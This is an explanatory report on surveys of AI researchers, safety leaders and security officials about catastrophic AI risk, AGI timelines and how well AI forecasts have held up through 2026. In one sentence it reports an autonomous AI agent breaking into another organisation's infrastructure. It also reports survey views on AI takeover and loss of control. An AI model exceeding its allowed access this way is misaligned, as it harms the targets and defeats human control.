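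These are good arguments against the extreme version of the objection. They are weaker against a milder version, in which people answer 5% to mean something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it" and could just as easily have answered 1% or 2%. The last argument is also open to doubt, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it, so higher estimates may lead to more thought rather than result from it.

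AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the format effect, and it is unclear which answers deserve more trust. Mentioning lightning may have corrected people's sense of scale, or it may have given them a tiny number to start from. The institute changed the examples and the answer format together, so the comparison with ordinary percentages can't separate their effects. The tournament suggests that people's actual beliefs lie somewhere between the two sets of answers. Superforecasters, who have a lot of practice with small probabilities, gave a median of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which is far below 5% but tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 20 million.

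AI Impacts could settle much of this by giving half of the respondents in its next survey the "1 in X" format, as it already splits respondents between two formats for questions about dates.

### More safety research, and perhaps a slower pace

Researchers agree more about what to do than about how likely a catastrophe is. In 2023, 70% of respondents said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time, up from 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than making it more capable.

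AI Impacts described to respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at the time than other AI problems. Perhaps they thought it too distant, or too hard to make progress on with 2023 systems.

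Researchers disagreed when AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred rate, October 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

In total, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. Nearly two-thirds did not choose a slower pace, even though respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the most common practical objection to slowing down, that a cautious company or country would fall behind a reckless one.

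Three years later, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). Comparing this result with the 35% doesn't establish that support for a slowdown has risen by at least 15 points, because a trend needs similar samples and similar questions. AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general and offered nothing stronger than "much slower", whereas the newer figure combines people who want to slow frontier development with people who want to stop it. A researcher who wants faster progress on medical AI and a halt to the largest models could therefore be on opposite sides in the two surveys. Judging how far the newer result represents the field would also require knowing who sponsored the survey and how the organisers chose respondents,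 which the headline figure doesn't show.

Other events of 2026 make a real shift plausible. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement argues that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone, but it does not call for a slowdown now.

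In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole industry. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just announced that he was leaving because he considered both Anthropic and OpenAI irresponsible.

Statements and resignations show that some people close to the work feel strongly enough to act in public, which anonymous survey answers don't show. But a petition counts only the people who sign it, not the colleagues who read it and disagreed or would have preferred to go faster, so it can't establish whether the 39% figure from 2023 has shrunk.

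## Who counts as an expert, and who replies?

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety answered much the same question, and their median was 25%. AI advanced a lot between the two surveys, but most of the gap probably comes from who was asked.

### Ways of choosing experts

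There is no official register of AI experts. Pew Research Center (2025) compiled its own list of authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Between August and October 2024, it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pollsters who survey the public can compare their sample with a census and give more weight to groups that replied too rarely. Pew left the experts' answers unweighted because it had no reliable figures on AI experts as a whole.

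Every way of drawing up such a list brings in some kinds of knowledge and favours some opinions.

| Experts | What they know best | Views the choice tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Recent authors at named conferences | Current methods, usually in one narrow area | AI research is worth a career |
| Members of a scientific society | The field over a longer period | Possibly, established approaches will last |
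| Hand-picked leaders | Work that has already been influential | Whatever the organisers consider serious |
| Staff of AI companies | Unreleased systems and spending plans | AGI is achievable, perhaps soon |
| AI safety specialists | Arguments about how AI could cause disaster | The danger is large and fairly near |
| Policy practitioners | How governments make decisions | AI is a matter of national security |

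Recent authors are the least selected for their opinions about AGI, since they qualify by publishing on any AI topic. But Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may still over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. A student who decides that AI is a dead end will usually study something else, so a survey of AI authors would miss that opinion even if every author replied.

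The choice of conferences also affects who counts as an expert. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts leaves out the leading conferences on AI and ethics, such as FAccT and AIES. Someone who studies how hiring software discriminates may know more about AI's effects on people than most machine-learning researchers do, but AI Impacts would not invite them unless they also published at one of its six venues.

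Company staff know things that outsiders can't, and they also have the most obvious reasons for bias. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may expect such growth because they have seen the newest systems, or they may have joined a company because they already expected it, and interviews at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

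*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares the years by which several groups thought AGI had a 25% chance of arriving. The year was 2026 for company leaders asked in January 2025, about 2032 for researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, and in the late 2040s for superforecasters asked in 2022. The groups used different definitions of AGI and answered at different times. 80,000 Hours gives some weight to the company leaders because they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although they also want to raise money and promote their products.

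### How AI Impacts recruits its researchers

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and searched their papers and other sources for email addresses. It announced the survey to all of them early in October. On 11 October it sent the first invitations to two pilot groups, each with 5% of the addresses. It offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and the other nothing. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the other pilot group. It sent at least four reminders and closed the survey on 24 October.

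The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it named some of the organisers, with their affiliations, and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could have found out more.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Addresses that worked | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
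| Finished | 2,650 |

The response rate was 15% of working addresses, which is respectable for a large email survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% with similar methods. But some medical journals ask for at least 60%, because a high rate limits how much the people who didn't reply could have changed the result.

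Once a researcher had started, the software chose at random which questions to show, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This kept the survey to about 16 minutes. It also explains why only 655 people answered the question about extinction within 100 years. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped one, so some readers were wrong to take the 655 as a sign that the rest had refused.

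Random assignment doesn't bias the results, but it makes them less precise. For a share near 50%, the margin of sampling error is roughly 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of answers. The general extinction question had 149 answers in 2022, which gives a margin of about 8 percentage points, and 1,321 in 2023, which gives a margin of under 3. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* criticised the 2022 round for its small sample and for drawing on only two machine-learning conferences. Both criticisms were fair, and AI Impacts largely addressed them in 2023, although it still left out ethics conferences.

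### Do worried researchers reply more often?

A larger sample doesn't help if the wrong people are in it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about several such surveys, suggests that the least speculative researchers might think the issue stupid and not respond. The post also describes AI Impacts' 2016 survey as covering 1,634 experts, but that is the number invited, and only 352 replied.

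Of the 15,681 people with working addresses who didn't take part in the 2023 survey, 97% never opened it, so the questions can't have put them off. They could have reacted only to the emails or to what they already knew about the organisers.

In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question also reached the end of the survey, where one of the two extinction questions was. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who left were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped that question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still a probability of 5%. This argument is much weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. It also doesn't cover the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. Extinction came up only on the third page, so many of them probably left before they saw it.

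The best evidence against the charge that people replied because they feared extinction comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest option came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and the next was for people who had come across the subject in conversation a few times. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have led people who chose either option to spend 15 minutes on a survey, but their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%.

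One table in Grace and colleagues' appendix seems to contradict this. In it, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of people who had thought little about it. That would put the first group's median above 10%, but another table in the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5%. At least one of the tables must be wrong. The 71% figure is less believable because it is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance.

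AI Impacts also has some evidence on whether its reputation attracts respondents who are worried about AI. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Each version got a response rate of 8% or 9% before the reminders. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation changed at the same time, but if one of the logos had strongly attracted people, the response rates would probably have shown it.

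### Who is missing

AI Impacts looked up public information, such as gender, region, employer and citations, for random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Several groups were clearly under-represented.

| Group | How often they replied | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median extinction risk as academics, 5% |
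| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| People with 1,000 or more citations | 69% of the average rate | Little difference on extremely bad outcomes |
| People from Asia | 84% of the average rate | HLMI 11 years earlier, median extinction risk 10% |

The gender gap can't have changed the overall results much, because only about one in ten researchers in either sample was a woman. The regional gap matters more, but correcting it would move the HLMI date slightly earlier and, if anything, raise the estimated risk. The industry gap is the largest. It didn't affect the median risk, but it means the survey includes relatively few people with access to unreleased systems.

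Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, suspects that people who get less email and are keener to be heard reply more often, which would favour junior researchers. The citation figures support this. The effect on the results depends on how seniority is measured. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, close to the 58% among all respondents. But only 48% of those with at least 20 years in their current field did, so their median was just below 5%. A sample with more of these veterans would therefore have appeared slightly less worried.

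These checks cover only what AI Impacts could find out about people who didn't reply, and those people's opinions aren't public. The test using respondents who had hardly thought about the subject is also limited, because it removes people who may have replied out of worry but can't add the sceptics who didn't reply.

Some researchers object to how the survey questions are framed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism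 for it. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

A short calculation shows how different the silent majority would have to be. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median for everyone AI Impacts reached stays at 5% or more only if at least half of them would have said the same. If q is the share of non-respondents who would have, the break-even point is:

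0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × q = 0.5

This gives a q of about 49%. If non-respondents were ten percentage points less likely than respondents to answer 5% or more, the true median would be below 5%. AI Impacts' checks don't rule out a difference of that size. For the median to be zero, over half of the non-respondents would have to answer exactly 0%, whereas at most 36% of respondents did. The evidence therefore supports a typical estimate of a few percent more strongly than it supports one of exactly 5%.

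Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding. Scientific American notes that several of the group's funders promote effective altruism, which has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. AI Impacts replies that it finds funding for such work easily and spent much of it on paying respondents, which would be an odd expense for someone who wanted a biased sample. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate bias. Dietterich's complaint doesn't depend on deliberate bias, because organisers who sincerely believe a danger is important will naturally ask more questions about it.

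### Safety leaders and security officials

The 59 safety leaders whose median answer was 25% were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Their answers ranged from 5%, which was the median among researchers in 2023, to 95%. Their question covered only disasters before 2100, while the researchers' general question had no deadline.

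Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, compared with 2116 in AI Impacts' 2023 forecast for full automation of all occupations. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The wording closely follows AI Impacts' question about full automation of labor, except that up to a tenth of roles may remain.

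The middle half of the leaders gave years between 2031 and 2036. This close agreement could reflect selection rather than knowledge, and the organisers cautioned that the group was self-selected. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to run an AI safety organisation today. People who worry mainly about surveillance or discrimination tend to call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would attend a meeting on existential security.

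The survey is more useful for learning what these leaders want to do. When asked where their community should direct its resources, 73% wanted to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On the danger of AI itself taking over, the average answer leaned slightly towards spending less. Selection bias can't easily explain this second result, since many people enter the field because they worry about that danger.

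The Harvard audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was even more worried than these specialists, although most of its members presumably didn't work on AI safety. Who chooses to attend may affect the answers more than professional knowledge does.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security practitioners and policymakers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and people from the executive and legislative branches, and 93% had worked on AI policy (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards.

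Over half also said that the risk of people losing control of AI, possibly causing a catastrophe, was at or above the level they considered acceptable. This can't be compared with the researchers' 5%, because each answer depends on how much risk the official would accept as well as how much they see. An official who sees a risk of one in 100,000 would be in that majority if they would accept only one in a million.

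Security officials know what hostile states try to do and may have read intelligence that academics can't see, but they may know less about the technical obstacles. In the IST survey, 70% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the survey, said this was more agreement than she usually finds among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The officials may have agreed more because they understand the threat better, or because they know less than biologists about how much can go wrong in laboratory work.

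Recent news may also have influenced respondents. IST began the survey just after Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. The survey closed shortly before an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which an autonomous AI agent broke into another organisation's infrastructure. A survey a month later might have found even more concern about control.

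### Building AI and forecasting it

Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast badly. 80,000 Hours points out that someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, without being good at judging trends across the field. The date of AGI also depends on investment, electricity, chip supply and regulation, which a machine-learning degree doesn't cover. Grace and colleagues accept this, and note that specialists in other subjects have often predicted poorly.

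They add that the average of many rough guesses can still be fairly accurate. This works when people's errors are independent and cancel out. If individual answers vary by about 30 percentage points, averaging 2,500 of them reduces the random error to 30 ÷ √2,500, or 0.6 points. But if something like shared enthusiasm for the field or a leading question makes everyone's answer 10 points too high, the average is also 10 points too high, however many people reply.

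Professional forecasters also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave this a median chance of 20%, while superforecasters gave it 8%. The specialists know more about AI, but people who choose to specialise in forecasting it may also be more likely to expect dramatic change.

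Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer, and would rather fund research into each risk and benefit. Grace defends the survey on two grounds. First, people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and a survey can disprove that even if all its probabilities are wrong. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, because they have to assume something about a technology's future whether they hurry it or regulate it. The first point is stronger, since respondents only have to report their own opinions. On the second, Grace and Dietterich are closer than they seem, because Grace also thinks that the answers are rough estimates and that urgent, dedicated study of the risks is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

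## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet. Most of the dates in the surveys are decades away, and even the American public's unusually early one from 2018 has not passed. But many of the same people also forecast test scores, company revenues and achievements in mathematics, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. AI has usually progressed faster than the typical forecaster expected, and the largest error by far was in mathematics.

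The forecasts below come from Todd's October 2026 scorecard, the Forecasting Research Institute's reports on its LEAP panel, and a review by the research group Epoch AI of a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025.

| Question | Who forecast | When | Median answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem? | ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
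| Will AI solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040? | LEAP experts | 2025 | 60% | Yes, September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Around December 2024 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | LEAP panellists | 2025 | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | Late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
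| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters, public | April–May 2026 | 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Around December 2024 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | Before July 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
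| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Around December 2024 | 2% | About 0.6% |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a similar set of programming problems. The second FrontierMath row gives only an upper limit because Todd reports a personal forecast of 32% and says it was higher than most.

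### Two Millennium Prize problems

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* settled a question that mathematicians had studied for about 90 years. They wanted to know whether, under the equations that describe how fluids move, a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth outside force acting on it. Some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Todd wrote in October that formal validation could take several years, but OpenAI had released the Lean version along with the proof.

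On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the second result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), the proof was found "working with Claude". The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper.

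A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as it was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and not some other theorem. They also ran several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 files compiled without an error.

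Whether AI "solved" these problems depends on how much human help a judge allows. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, gave different versions of it to different groups of agents and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Alpöge was more closely involved in the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Either result is enough for LEAP's question, which counts substantial help from AI. Navier–Stokes is the safer example for ESPAI's question.

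### How surprising was 2026?

The ESPAI median was 28 years too late, but a median of 2054 is not a prediction that nothing will happen before then. Someone who gives an even chance by 2054 must also give some chance to 2026. To estimate it, suppose that the chance of success, if it hasn't happened yet, is the same each year, and call it h. An even chance over the 30 years from the end of 2024 then means:

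(1 − h)³⁰ = 0.5

This makes h, the yearly chance, about 2.3%, which adds up to about 4% by September 2026. The same calculation for LEAP's forecast of 60% by 2040 gives about 7% by September 2026. Both the 4% and the 7% are probably too high, since most people would have expected the yearly chance to start low and rise as AI improved.

LEAP's scoring therefore makes its experts look more accurate than they were. Under its squared-error rule, a 60% forecast of an event that happens gets a penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast, so the experts scored quite well. But their forecast was consistent with the event not happening until the late 2030s, and it happened within about a year. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027.

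Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Test scores

People who expected AGI very soon forecast short-term test scores much more accurately. AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so they resembled the AI safety community more than the AI research field. They predicted the best AI score on each of five tests at the end of 2025.

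| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

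Two of the five medians were almost exactly right and one was too high. These forecasts were slightly less impressive than they look from the starting scores, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and about two-thirds of the respondents made their forecasts after the announcement. On Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, Epoch AI thinks some people ignored the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid publishing evidence that their models could hack.

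LEAP's panellists answered later than AI Digest's respondents and had more recent results to go on, but they expected less progress. Most put FrontierMath below 32% at the end of 2026, whereas AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, five years ahead of that forecast.

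According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems, so the 33% score means that the model solved five. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight. With so few problems, chance could change the percentage a lot, but it would take extreme luck to explain the gap between these scores and the forecast of 14%.

A paper the institute published in September 2025 found that both superforecasters and specialists had made the same mistake in earlier forecasts, underestimating progress on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). This makes it harder to attribute the later misses to one unusual year.

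Todd offers two explanations for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Progress then followed the faster one. Todd also read percentages too literally. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but people who see a gain of two points tend to expect another two.

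The panel did better on the task-length question, perhaps because LEAP asked it in April 2026, when the faster trend was obvious. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The panel's main error was expecting that figure to double by December instead of within weeks. Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year still seemed on track in October.

### Who came closest?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

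Experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts, and experts tend to predict more progress when they differ, according to the institute's late 2025 summary. But by spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years earlier than experts did. In early 2026, their median date for an AI system to overtake superforecasters on a forecasting test called ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

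For company leaders there is a much harsher verdict in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included three by company heads:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
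- Elon Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The ledger conflicts with Todd's assessment less than it seems to. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are bound to include some of the wildest, and counts a claim that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd gives credit for being close. The ledger's standard is more useful for deciding whether to believe a deadline, and Todd's is more useful for judging how fast AI is moving. Five cases are too few to establish a success rate under either standard.

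Todd also rates *AI 2027* highly. This scenario, written in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Overall progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but revenue has grown faster. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd has argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, and so has some interest in finding that slow forecasts failed. However, Todd's own forecasts are among those marked as too slow.

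### What forecasters got right, and what they expected too soon

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". This was an easy forecast, since economies rarely change much in 18 months, but it is a useful check on the rest of the record. AI scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in under two years without a visible effect on national output.

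Forecasters got revenue more wrong than any other economic measure. AI Digest's respondents started from an out-of-date figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI calculates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the old number explains only a small part of the error. Todd's median forecast for 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may be too high.

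AI Digest's respondents also expected the public to start worrying about AI sooner than it did. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, about three times the actual share. Some expected job losses or safety fears to raise that share suddenly. Respondents may have overestimated how much other people think about AI because they think about it so often themselves.

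Their record on dangerous capabilities was mixed. OpenAI rated its models' risk in several areas, and the survey asked how likely each rating was to rise during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average penalty under the squared-error rule is:

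(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The weapons forecast accounted for most of the error. Many respondents correctly doubted that AI could design truly new threats, but they didn't expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and such help was enough for the higher rating.

The oldest forecasts that have come due are from the 2016 ESPAI, whose respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. Translation was roughly on time and essays came a few years early. Truck driving looks late, because people still drive nearly all trucks. Several smaller tasks probably also took longer than expected, although the later dates that Grace and colleagues reported for most of them in 2023 are partly an artefact.

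### Why scoring is harder than it looks

OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. ESPAI counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could finish it within a year, so this one was feasible by September 2025, nine months after the researchers answered "2054".

It can be hard to tell when AI becomes able to do a task. In August 2026, Anthropic described an attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found a smaller new result. A judge at the time would have marked the hypothesis as still out of reach, but the proof appeared three months later. If no lab attempts a task, such as some of the household chores on ESPAI's list, a judge may never find out whether AI can do it. People may also keep driving trucks long after machines could replace them, because of the law and the cost of new vehicles.

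Tasks that are easy to score may also be the ones that AI masters first. A computer can mark a FrontierMath answer or check a Lean proof immediately, so companies can train a model on millions of attempts and reward it whenever it succeeds. There is no comparable automatic check for managing a team or judging which research project deserves funding. Forecasters also need easily scored tasks to settle their questions, so if AI learns fastest on those tasks, a record of settled forecasts will exaggerate its progress on work in general.

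Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many superforecasters who expected AI to pass the ForecastBench test early also thought that passing wouldn't mean much. Many of the test's questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to figures matters more than judgment. The human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one might pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and would lose business if machines replaced them, but its point about repeated attempts is sound.

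### Should AGI dates move earlier?

They should, but by much less than the 28-year miss in mathematics might suggest. Take an invented forecaster who gives a 30% chance to a "fast" world, with AGI in the early 2030s, and 70% to a "slow" one, with AGI around 2050. Before 2026, this forecaster thinks AI has a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of that year in the fast world and a 5% chance in the slow one. After the Navier–Stokes proof, the chance of being in the fast world should be:

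(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.72

The Riemann hypothesis result is not independent of the first result, so it would be a mistake to repeat the calculation for it, which would raise 72% to 94%. The same general improvement in AI made both results possible, and once the first had happened, the second was much less surprising in either world. Most of the rows in the table at the start of this section are related in the same way. They are closer to one large surprise, that progress sped up after 2024 and didn't slow down again, than to nine separate ones.

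The answer also depends on how closely mathematics is tied to everything else. If the forecaster treats mathematics as a special case because computers can check proofs, a breakthrough might be almost as likely in a slow world as in a fast one. If its chance is 10% in the fast world, rather than 30%, and still 5% in the slow one, a breakthrough raises the probability of the fast world only from 30% to 46%.

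AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that respondents to AI Digest's survey were about right on test scores and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents with later dates did just as well over the year, and Epoch AI found them slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. A good record on test scores can't settle when AGI will arrive, because two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if only one of them thinks the tests capture most of what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

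The case for earlier dates is stronger for some definitions of AGI than for others. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, and its panel gave its dates in spring 2026, before either proof. The panel's even chance in 2057–58 now looks too late, because the difficulty of original research was one of the clearest reasons to expect a long wait, and AI has begun to do it. ESPAI's definition of HLMI also requires machines to wire houses and perform surgery, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon robots will do that. Researchers also don't seem to have based their HLMI dates on forecasts for individual tasks. In 2023 they gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but a year later they gave 2054 as the date for solving a single mathematics problem.

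## What does the public expect and fear?

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at almost all work by 2026. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier had put a similar milestone in 2061. Pollsters have rarely asked the public for a date since 2018, and now ask far more often how people feel about AI.

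### A forecast for 2026

Zhang and Dafoe worked with GovAI, an AI governance research group. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, defines HLMI as machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The definition excludes jury service and similar tasks, as AI Impacts' surveys did.

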